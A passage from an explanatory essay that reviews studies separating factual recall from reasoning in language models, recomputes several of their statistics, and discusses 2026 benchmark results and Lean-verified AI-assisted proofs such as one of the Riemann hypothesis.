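The paper's definitions support that suspicion. It defines a contradiction as a pair of statements that cannot both be true in any possible situation, but a drug can be too dangerous to give a patient and still lower her blood sugar. In another item, 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with silver sulfadiazine, and the statement to judge is that the drug speeds healing. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether it does, so the answer should be "neutral". The template for such items labels them "contradiction", yet the discussion of this example treats "neutral" as correct. If the scoring followed the template, models that correctly answered "neutral" were marked wrong.

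The prompts also differed, in that only the one for the paired questions included an instruction to use established medical knowledge. The prompt for the reasoning items was just a question about how the statement relates to the description, and a model that followed it literally would not use its knowledge of metformin.

Recognising a fact is also easier than recalling it. The paired question is a true-or-false question that names the danger, so a guess is right half the time. A model could answer it correctly and still fail to recall lactic acidosis when given the patient's case. Its weakness would then be in k, not r.

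Finally, each task had only ten items. The models answered each item ten times, but most of the repeated answers agreed, so they add little independent evidence. Jullien and colleagues call their conclusions indicative rather than definitive.

Some of the failures are errors however the labels are interpreted. One item describes a woman with a mild fever and pain near a kidney but no cough, and states that pneumonia is ruled out. A model accepted the statement because pneumonia seemed unlikely. Yet when the paired question stated that pneumonia could not be completely ruled out, models agreed with that too.

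### Putting the facts in the prompt

If a model fails because it lacks a fact, supplying the fact should help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test called KRUX on this principle in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. A strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, first works through a science question. It then extracts a list of general facts from its reasoning, leaving out anything specific to the question or its answer. A weaker model gets the question and this list. For comparison, the weaker model also answers with a list drawn from its own reasoning, so that both prompts have the same form.

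The weaker models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, along with reasoning versions that Li and colleagues made by fine-tuning them on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The table shows results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. For the reasoning versions, it includes only those trained on both mathematics and science.

| Model | Score with own facts | Score with DeepSeek-R1's facts | Implied k | Implied r |
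|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2% | 47.2% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Qwen, reasoning version | 40.8% | 54.5% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Llama | 29.1% | 43.6% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Llama, reasoning version | 39.4% | 54.7% | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The original models did better when given DeepSeek-R1's facts than the reasoning versions did with only their own facts. Li and colleagues report a relative advantage of 10 percent or more, or about 4 to 6 percentage points. They conclude that retrieving the relevant knowledge is a key bottleneck.

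The last two columns are a rough calculation that is not in the paper. If a model guesses whenever it cannot work out an answer, it gets a quarter of those questions right by chance. Without these lucky guesses, Qwen would get about 12 percent of the questions right with its own facts and 30 percent with DeepSeek-R1's. If DeepSeek-R1's list always contained the facts needed, r would be 0.30 and k would be 0.12 / 0.30, or about 0.4.

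By this estimate, the models were poor at both recalling the facts and using them. Even when given the list, they worked out no more than about 40 percent of the questions. The true r is probably somewhat higher, because DeepSeek-R1 also makes mistakes and some of its lists must have lacked necessary facts.

Training on written reasoning seems to have improved both recall and use. If it had improved only recall, the reasoning versions should have lost their advantage once every model had the same list. On GPQA they kept it, at about 7 points for Qwen and 11 for Llama. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test, the advantage shrank from 6.7 to 2.8 points for Qwen and from 16.1 to 12.2 for Llama, so some of the benefit on that test came from better recall.

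Li and colleagues took a version of Qwen trained only on mathematical reasoning, extracted the facts it used on MMLU-Pro questions, and quizzed both it and the original Qwen on them. The original got 82.5 percent right and the mathematics-trained version 81.5 percent. Yet putting those facts in the original's prompt raised its MMLU-Pro score from 59.0 to 63.7 percent. The mathematics training had evidently made the model better at recalling what it already knew, without teaching it much new science.

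But a list of relevant facts also shows the solver which facts are relevant. Suppose a solver knows both formulas for an expanding gas and is about to use the constant-temperature one for the insulated cylinder. If the prompt mentions that T × V^(γ−1) stays constant in a reversible expansion without heat transfer, the solver may switch to the right law. KRUX would count this as a benefit of added knowledge, although the solver's mistake was using a formula where it doesn't apply. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a list can narrow the search in this way and describe the gain for the original models as an upper bound.

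Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues collected 1,260 questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong when set to think briefly but right when set to think at length. Human reviewers examined a sample of 80 and attributed 90 percent of the failures to insufficient reasoning. This does not conflict with the KRUX result, because the selection excluded questions that a model could not answer for lack of a fact. If a model can solve a question just by thinking longer, it must already have had the knowledge or been able to work it out.

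### Matched problems from different sciences

In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) kept the reasoning the same and varied the knowledge. Their IsoSci test has 144 pairs of short problems from different sciences. In one pair, a physics problem gives the amount, temperature and volume of a gas and asks for its pressure, while a chemistry problem gives the concentration and dissociation constant of a weak acid and asks for its pH. Both require recalling a formula, substituting the values and computing the result.

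The study compared five pairs of model configurations, one reasoning and one standard in each pair. Some pairs used two different models, such as o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, while others used the same model with its reasoning setting on and off. A problem counts as a gain if the reasoning configuration gets it right and the standard one gets it wrong.

The argument is that better reasoning should help with both problems in a pair, because they have the same structure. If only one of them shows a gain, the benefit must have come from knowledge. The knowledge-dependence ratio is the share of pairs with any gain in which just one problem gained. Across the five comparisons, only the source problem gained in 41 cases, only its partner in 22, and both in 6:

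(41 + 22) / (41 + 22 + 6) = 63/69 = 91.3%

Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that on short problems of this kind, reasoning modes mainly extend knowledge retrieval and do not improve the logical procedure.

The ratio cannot support that conclusion, because gains that occur at random would also make it high. Suppose each problem gains with probability g, independently of its partner. Exactly one problem in a pair gains with probability 2g(1 − g), and both gain with probability g². The expected ratio is then

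2g(1 − g) / [2g(1 − g) + g²] = 1 − g/(2 − g)

When gains are rare, two in the same pair are much rarer, so the ratio expected by chance is close to 100 percent. It would fall to 50 percent only if reasoning produced gains on two thirds of all the problems.

The paper does not make this comparison, but its counts allow it. The 63 one-sided cases and 6 shared ones make 63 + 2 × 6 = 75 gains. Five comparisons on 288 problems gave 1,440 opportunities, so g is 75/1,440, or about 0.052. The expected ratio is therefore 97.3 percent, higher than the 91.3 percent that Abdaljalil and colleagues observed.

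So shared gains were, if anything, more common than expected by chance (6 versus about 2). This suggests some benefit from shared structure, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The evidence is weak, though, because 4 of the 6 came from one comparison, between QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and two problems in a pair can also improve together because they have the same format or are equally hard.

One-sided gains are also to be expected because a problem that the standard configuration already solves cannot show a gain. With its reasoning setting off, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 62 percent of the problems, so many pairs had only one problem left to improve. Abdaljalil and colleagues recognise that a reasoning benefit confined to the harder problem would count as knowledge-dependent.

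Many of the gains may also have been noise. Switching reasoning on fixed 21 answers and broke 20 in Qwen3-32B, and it fixed 8 and broke 9 in Gemini 2.0 Flash. With gains and losses this close, sorting the fixed answers into knowledge and reasoning may not mean much. Switching reasoning on was also a weak intervention, because every configuration included instructions to think step by step. In a sample of responses, the final answers were about as long with reasoning off as with it on.

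Some pairs are also poorly matched. The two problems in a pair are supposed to need different knowledge, but in a second published example, both need the central limit theorem to find the probability that a sample average falls in a given range. The answer listed for the chemistry version, 0.6247, is copied from the other problem. The correct answer is about 0.878, so a model that solved the problem would be marked wrong.

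### An invented world

Matched problems don't show how much the model remembers about each subject. For *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) removed most of what a model could remember by changing names. They took 161,000 facts from the database Wikidata and had a language model write 6,290 linked documents about them, in two versions. One version uses the real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The sentences and the links between documents are otherwise the same, so a question takes the same number of hops in both versions.

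A model's knowledge advantage is the difference between its scores in the two worlds. Gu and colleagues measured it for six models on 1,200 questions of up to four hops. They scored answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the expected answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Without documents, the models scored about 20 in the real world and nearly 0 in the invented one, as expected, because they could not have memorized where an invented person like Caleb Ardent works. When the models received ten documents, including all the necessary ones and some irrelevant ones, they did as well in the invented world as in the real one, or better. Gu and colleagues suggest that memories of the real world can distract a model from the text it is given.

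In one intermediate condition, a retrieval program searched for documents once before the model answered. Scores rose in both worlds but more in the real one, so the knowledge advantage grew by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini. In another, the model could alternate between reasoning and searching, and the advantage fell to 5.2 points below its level without documents. The retrieval program, which itself relied on a language model, consistently found fewer of the right documents in the invented world. Most of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from finding the facts rather than combining them.

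In a second task, the models had to get from one document to another by following links. When GPT-5-mini could see only the names of the links, it reached its target about 30 percentage points more often in the real world. Letting it read the pages narrowed the gap by 9.3 points. The models' written reasoning helps explain the advantage. One model trying to reach the Brussels area wrote that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, its reasoning in 48 percent of steps named something it had not seen on any page.

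As in the earlier experiments with invented people, the model cannot have memorized the right answer. But Gu and colleagues changed only names and dates, so a model can still use everything it knows about arithmetic, physical laws and general concepts such as what a university does. An invented version of the gas problem might give helium a new name and say that it is monatomic, but the solver would still have to remember the first law of thermodynamics. The design can therefore show whether a model follows a chain of unfamiliar facts, but not whether it can tell when a law applies.

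### Signals inside the network

All these designs infer k and r from answers. Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of recall and reasoning inside the network. They collected scores from 16 models on 24 benchmarks, each of which they had classified as mainly about knowledge or mainly about reasoning. They took internal measurements from fewer models, and used only Qwen2.5-7B to compare all 24 benchmarks, recording its activity after it had read each question and before it answered.

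Wang and colleagues measured how widely attention was spread over the text in each layer, and what share of the numbers in the layer's output were close to zero. In the lower layers, this share varied between benchmarks, but much of the variation came from how the prompts ended. When they added "Answer:" to every prompt, the differences shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed considerably. The share did not differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks with or without this change, and they draw no conclusion about knowledge and reasoning from this measure alone.

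Linear probes gave a clearer contrast. As in the experiments on answers that models settle before reasoning, the researchers tried to read an answer from the network before it wrote anything, but this time they looked for the correct option rather than the one the model would choose. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. On the two knowledge benchmarks, the probes recovered the correct option increasingly well from the middle layers upwards. On the logic and mathematics benchmarks, they did little better than always naming the most common option, except in Qwen, where they improved somewhat.

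We would expect this contrast if a network can look up a fact in a single pass but has to work out a calculation in writing. The contrast remained when the researchers swapped the prompt formats. But four benchmarks are a small basis for a general claim, and Wang and colleagues point out that a failed probe does not prove the information was absent. They also did not change anything inside the networks to see whether the answers would change, so their measurements show only associations, not causes.

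The results from ordinary testing are stronger. Asking for a chain of thought raised the average score on reasoning benchmarks in 14 of the 16 models, by a median of 3.6 points. On knowledge benchmarks, the average score rose in 9 models, and the median change was 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". A solver who has derived the answer should notice that it is missing, but the models' accuracy fell by a median of 34.6 points. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The models had apparently relied on seeing the right answer among the options, for both science facts and mathematics problems, though some may have been reluctant to choose "none of the above".

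### How far the studies really disagree

The stated conclusions of these studies contradict one another, in large part because "knowledge" and "reasoning" mean different things in different studies.

| Study | What counts as having the knowledge | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Jullien and colleagues | Judging a stated fact to be true | Models know the facts and cannot reason with them |
| Li and colleagues | Having the fact in the prompt | Retrieving the facts is a key bottleneck |
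| Abdaljalil and colleagues | Inferred from a gain on only one of two matched problems | Reasoning modes mostly help with knowledge |
| Gu and colleagues | Remembering facts about named people, places and things | Remembered facts give an advantage that searching only reduces |
| Wang and colleagues | Scoring well on benchmarks that mostly test facts | A chain of thought helps with reasoning and not detectably with knowledge |

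The clearest case is the apparent conflict between the clinical study and KRUX. Suppose a model can identify metformin as dangerous for this patient when asked, but does not recall this while assessing her treatment. Jullien and colleagues would call this a failure of reasoning because the model knows the fact, while Li and colleagues would call it a failure to retrieve knowledge because reminding the model would help. Both papers describe models that can recognise a fact but do not bring it up when they need it. Qwen's gain from being given facts it already knew is the better evidence for this, because it does not depend on the definition of "contradiction".

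How a study classifies knowledge and reasoning also affects its conclusions. Wang and colleagues count GPQA and MMLU-Pro as reasoning benchmarks, while noting that both require a lot of specialised knowledge. Li and colleagues found that supplying facts helped so much on these same two tests. A chain of thought could therefore raise a "reasoning" score partly by helping the model recall facts. Gu and colleagues would not count knowing that the heat-capacity ratio of a monatomic gas is 5/3 as factual knowledge, because it is not about anything with a proper name.

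Differences in tasks and models explain some of the remaining disagreement. OpenAI's o3-mini beat GPT-4o-mini by 19.2 points on GPQA but lost to it by 24.7 points on IsoSci, so researchers who used only GPQA would draw the opposite conclusion from those who used only IsoSci. IsoSci's problems take three to five steps, and a model that can solve them without much working has little to gain from doing more. The KRUX results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which probably have more trouble recalling graduate-level science than o3 does.

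Researchers still disagree about whether training a model to reason improves anything besides recall. Abdaljalil and colleagues say that for short problems it does not, but the ratio they report would be just as high if gains were distributed at random. Li and colleagues gave the original and reasoning versions of models the same facts, and the reasoning versions still did better on GPQA. This more direct test favours the view that such training improves how models use facts as well as how they recall them.

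None of the five studies put every version of a question to the same model. For the gas problem, that would mean asking the model to state the constant-temperature formula, say when it applies, judge whether the insulated cylinder meets that condition, and solve the whole problem with and without a reminder. If the model answered the first three correctly and still gave 1,729 J, a missing fact could not explain the error. If a bare reminder of the condition corrected the answer, the model could use the condition but had not recalled it without the reminder.

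## Whether larger and newer models close the gap

Most of the models in those experiments were small, and newer ones have replaced nearly all of them. A newer model may have more parameters, learn from more text, or do more computation while it answers, for example by writing a longer chain of thought. A new generation usually changes all three at once, along with the content of the training text.

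Leading developers seldom publish the size of their models or what they trained them on, so it is hard to tell which change caused an improvement. Comparisons between different sizes of model in the same open family come closest to isolating the effect of parameter count. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, instead keeps the number of parameters fixed, although R1 also had extra training.

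Few experiments vary only the amount of training text. In one from *Physics of Language Models*, increasing the training text of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from one to two trillion tokens raised its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 44.5 to 45.5 percent. The score moved by 2 or 3 points between consecutive checkpoints, so the difference may be noise. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens scored 60.6 percent, but it took nearly six times as much computing time to train as the smaller model did on the same text. The comparison therefore does not show that adding parameters is a better use of a fixed amount of computing time than adding text.

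### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022, after asking OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models as

gap = 1 − (questions with both hops and the combination right) / (questions with both hops right)

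A gap of 40 percent means that a model fails 40 percent of the questions whose parts it can answer.

The study's widest comparison used 100 questions from each of four tasks. The models had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, add 100 to a number and double the result, name the capital of the country where a park is located, or give the birth year of a book's author. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new question, with no explanation of the task. Only the reasoning models wrote a chain of thought before answering.

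| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. The gap did not shrink between the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, but a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. If a model knew both hops for half of the 400 questions, chance alone could move its gap by about 7 points in either direction. The largest Llama had also been trained to follow instructions, so size was not the only difference.

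A larger model can also answer more questions correctly while the gap stays the same, because it knows more of the single facts. Suppose a small model knows both facts needed for 100 questions and combines them correctly in 60. A larger model knows both facts for 300 questions and combines them correctly in 180. It gets three times as many right, but the gap is 40 percent for both models. The extra 200 questions probably involve more obscure books and parks, so the larger model's gap is also measured on harder questions.

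A larger model could close part of the gap by storing more direct associations, without getting better at combining facts. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, Khandelwal and Pavlick could read the opposite from the middle layers before the translation appeared. When the same model gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, so it seems to have gone straight from the film to the year. Accuracy on a task was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer appeared.

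The largest drop in the table, from 49 to 18 percent, was between GPT-4o and o4-mini, a reasoning model. OpenAI has not published how the two differ, and both can use external tools, so Khandelwal and Pavlick do not attribute the drop to any one cause. The DeepSeek pair is a cleaner comparison, and there the gap fell by only 10 points. Some of the remaining failures may have come from misunderstanding the task, since a model had to infer from ten examples that the number after a book title was the author's birth year and not, say, the year of publication.

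### Two lookups without writing, in small and large models

The best networks in *Physics of Language Models* answered only about half of the two-hop questions correctly, even when the prompt supplied both facts. They were at least 99 percent accurate when the prompt stated the requested birth year directly, so they could retrieve a fact but had trouble following the link from one person to another.

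Leading models did much better in tests in January 2026, although they had to recall the facts from memory. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.) The models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought.

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
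| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Each type of question had many possible answers and similarly varied intermediate answers, which limited how well a model could score by guessing. A model that always gave the most common final answer for a type would score below 5 percent.

The questions combined facts that people rarely mention together, so that models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. The questions also avoided descriptions that are practically names, such as "the 17th US president". That phrase appears so often beside "Andrew Johnson" that a network could treat the two as the same thing, which would turn a two-hop question into a single lookup.

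Missing facts do not explain the failures either. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8 percent of the combined questions when it could write out its reasoning. Users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the tester started the model's reply for it, limited the reply to 20 tokens and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that some reasoning went unreported and inflated the scores.

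The table's scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 come from prompts that included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 percent on two-hop questions and 18 percent on three-hop questions.

If a network makes each link between hops with the same probability, a score of 60 percent on two hops implies 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, on three. Gemini's three-hop score of 34 percent is close to that. On four hops, the expected score would be about 22 percent, but every model scored at or near chance. A fixed number of layers could produce a cut-off like this, though the tests did not measure what happens inside the networks.

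Lookups that must happen in sequence are harder for a network than lookups it can do in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 was right in all 128 attempts when asked to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. It was wrong in all 128 when asked which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The arithmetic in the second question is easier (76 + 6), but the network has to finish the sum before it can look up element 82, which is lead.

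Newer models were not always better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than its successor, Opus 4.5. Developers whose models normally write out their reasoning have little reason to train this skill, so it could decline while a model improves at nearly everything else.

The poor results from pretraining and the better ones from Gemini don't conflict, because the models differ so much. The networks in *Physics of Language Models* had at most 8 billion parameters and learned from web text, with no later training in answering questions. Leading models are much larger and have extensive later training. The closest comparison comes from a version of the January tests that put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and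 over 75 percent of the four-hop ones.

The content of the training text may matter as much as a model's size. Networks with under 100 million parameters can learn to follow several links in a prompt almost perfectly if their training includes examples of doing so, whereas a network 80 times larger trained on web text could barely follow one. *Physics of Language Models* therefore recommends adding such examples early in pretraining. If leading developers already do this, some of the improvement between model generations comes from better-chosen text and would not show up in a comparison of model sizes.

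### Hops on paper

Writing out the hops makes these questions much easier, but larger models still do not always follow the right chain. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on questions about sets of documents. Human annotators compared 1,080 of the written chains with the documents each question required. On the simplest of three question sets, most models followed the right chain about 80 percent of the time, and their answers were almost always correct. Larger models followed it more often, but the benefit of size levelled off on the two harder sets.

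The most persistent fault was consulting more documents than necessary. This is inefficient but does not make a step invalid, so the share of imperfect chains overstates how often the reasoning was wrong. On the hardest set, DeepSeek-R1's answers were very accurate even though its chains matched the required ones much less often.

Larger models also kept a running total for more turns in the adding task, so size helps with more than storing knowledge.

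### From 2 percent to 94 percent on FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a longer record of progress across model generations. Its 300 questions range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge even winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, according to *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* In a 2025 competition, eight teams of strong students and subject experts had four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 of the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but solved fewer questions than the teams did collectively.

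Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score on the benchmark was 2.0 percent before OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24 percent, and that it reached 40.7 percent in 2025. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a best score of 94 percent by September 2026. The best model's failure rate thus fell from about 59 to 6 percent in nine months. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had expected a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98 percent on the benchmark's hardest tier.

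These scores count correct final answers. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the benchmark uses only problems whose answer is an integer or another expression that is easy to grade, and that contests with such problems tend to require different skills from contests that ask for proofs. FrontierMath results, like the corrected physics scores, therefore do not show whether the derivations were valid.

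Todd, like most researchers, had also expected models to find it much harder to produce new insights than to solve problems with known answers. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each.

### Proofs that nobody could have memorised

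On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude of one of those seven, the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states where a certain function equals zero and has consequences for the distribution of prime numbers.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people have ever written themselves. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, so there was little danger of a correct proof of the wrong statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several independent programs then checked the proof, including two that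 have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Lean has verified that the conditions of each earlier result hold every time the proof relies on it, which is strong evidence that models can apply known results correctly.

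Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP are different (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from an n-by-n grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that this is not true of the permanent.

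A fixed power of n, n^k, equals exp(k × log n). Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c, and OpenAI's gives 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually outgrow every fixed power. Since the bounds differ, the proofs probably use different arguments, which would mean this success did not depend on one lucky idea.

A correct proof can still come with a poor explanation. In October, OpenAI released results including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to find. The proof has a Lean certificate. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for many years. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and its citations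 often irrelevant. She wrote that it mentioned earlier work "without discussing why it can be used despite impossibility results". When she asked OpenAI's model Astra to state the main claims clearly, it assembled them from all over the paper.

### Guessing at missing facts

Derivation is improving so quickly that recall may now sometimes be the weaker of the two. The testing firm Artificial Analysis looks at the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. The firm reported a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October it had reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

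This figure, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, depends more on whether a model guesses when it lacks an answer than on how many facts it knows. A model that knew 99 facts in 100 and guessed wrong on the last would have a rate of 100 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest of these four rates, but Artificial Analysis ranks it second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, for the number of facts it gets right. The same two models also lead the hard part of the firm's physics test, so good recall and good derivation seem to go together among the top models.

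The guessing rate matters for derivations because a wrong fact can spoil every later step. Suppose a derivation needs five obscure facts and a model has a 90 percent chance of knowing each one. It will know all five 59 percent of the time. If it guesses at 59 percent of the facts it doesn't know, and stops when it doesn't guess, about 22 percent of its attempts will be finished derivations with at least one false fact. For a model that knows just as much but guesses at only 4 percent of the facts it doesn't know, the figure is about 1 percent.

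More computation while answering does little to supply facts that a model never learned. A model can work out an integral it has forgotten, but it cannot derive the melting point of an obscure compound from a formula it knows. A long chain of thought can help a model retrieve facts it has learned, as the experiments with lists of facts suggested. A model with a search tool can look up facts it never learned.

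Whether recall or derivation is weaker also depends on how the model has to answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 could not write anything down, it knew almost every individual fact but often failed to combine them. When leading models can reason at length and check their work, they solve nearly all of FrontierMath but still give false answers to factual questions. However, these tests do not measure recall and derivation on a common scale, because nobody has shown that the factual questions are as difficult, relative to what experts know, as the mathematical ones.

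### Do the models reason?

Early models scored under 2 percent on FrontierMath, and Scientific American took this as a sign that they could not reason, because the questions were unlike those in their training. Newer models no longer score so low, but some doubts about their reasoning remain. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus finds it hard to reconcile the 2025 claim that reasoning models give only an "illusion of thinking" with their gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with a model solving an open problem in one attempt in May 2026.

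One version of the sceptical view is that a language model only recombines text it has seen. The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, makes ironic use of "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase for this idea. If the view means that models can only repeat, the new proofs are good evidence against it, because Claude had no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy and every step of the one it helped to write is valid.

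Proofs checked in Lean are weaker evidence that models reason reliably without help. Lean rejects invalid steps, so a model can make many mistakes and still finish with a valid proof. By the formula for horizon length, a model would need an error rate of about one line in 25 million to have an even chance of writing 17 million lines without an error. Claude almost certainly made mistakes that Lean caught. The proof shows what a model can do with a checker and a mathematician, but it gives little evidence of how accurate the model's steps are without them.

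The mathematician's contribution is also in dispute. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but argues that current AI could not have achieved it alone, because it took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI solved the problem by itself, but it has less force against the claim that models can derive new results, since OpenAI's model produced most of its October results from a single prompt. Whether Alpöge mainly chose which approaches to pursue or also repaired faulty arguments would matter here, but it is unclear from Marcus's account.

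The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object on different grounds in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that people should be able to share and understand a proof, and that it should give them insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. Their objection is about what mathematicians want from a proof, so someone could accept it and still agree that each line follows from the ones before.

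It is unclear how far this success extends beyond mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Theoretical physics is harder to test this way than mathematics, and AI agents have so far made less progress on its open problems.
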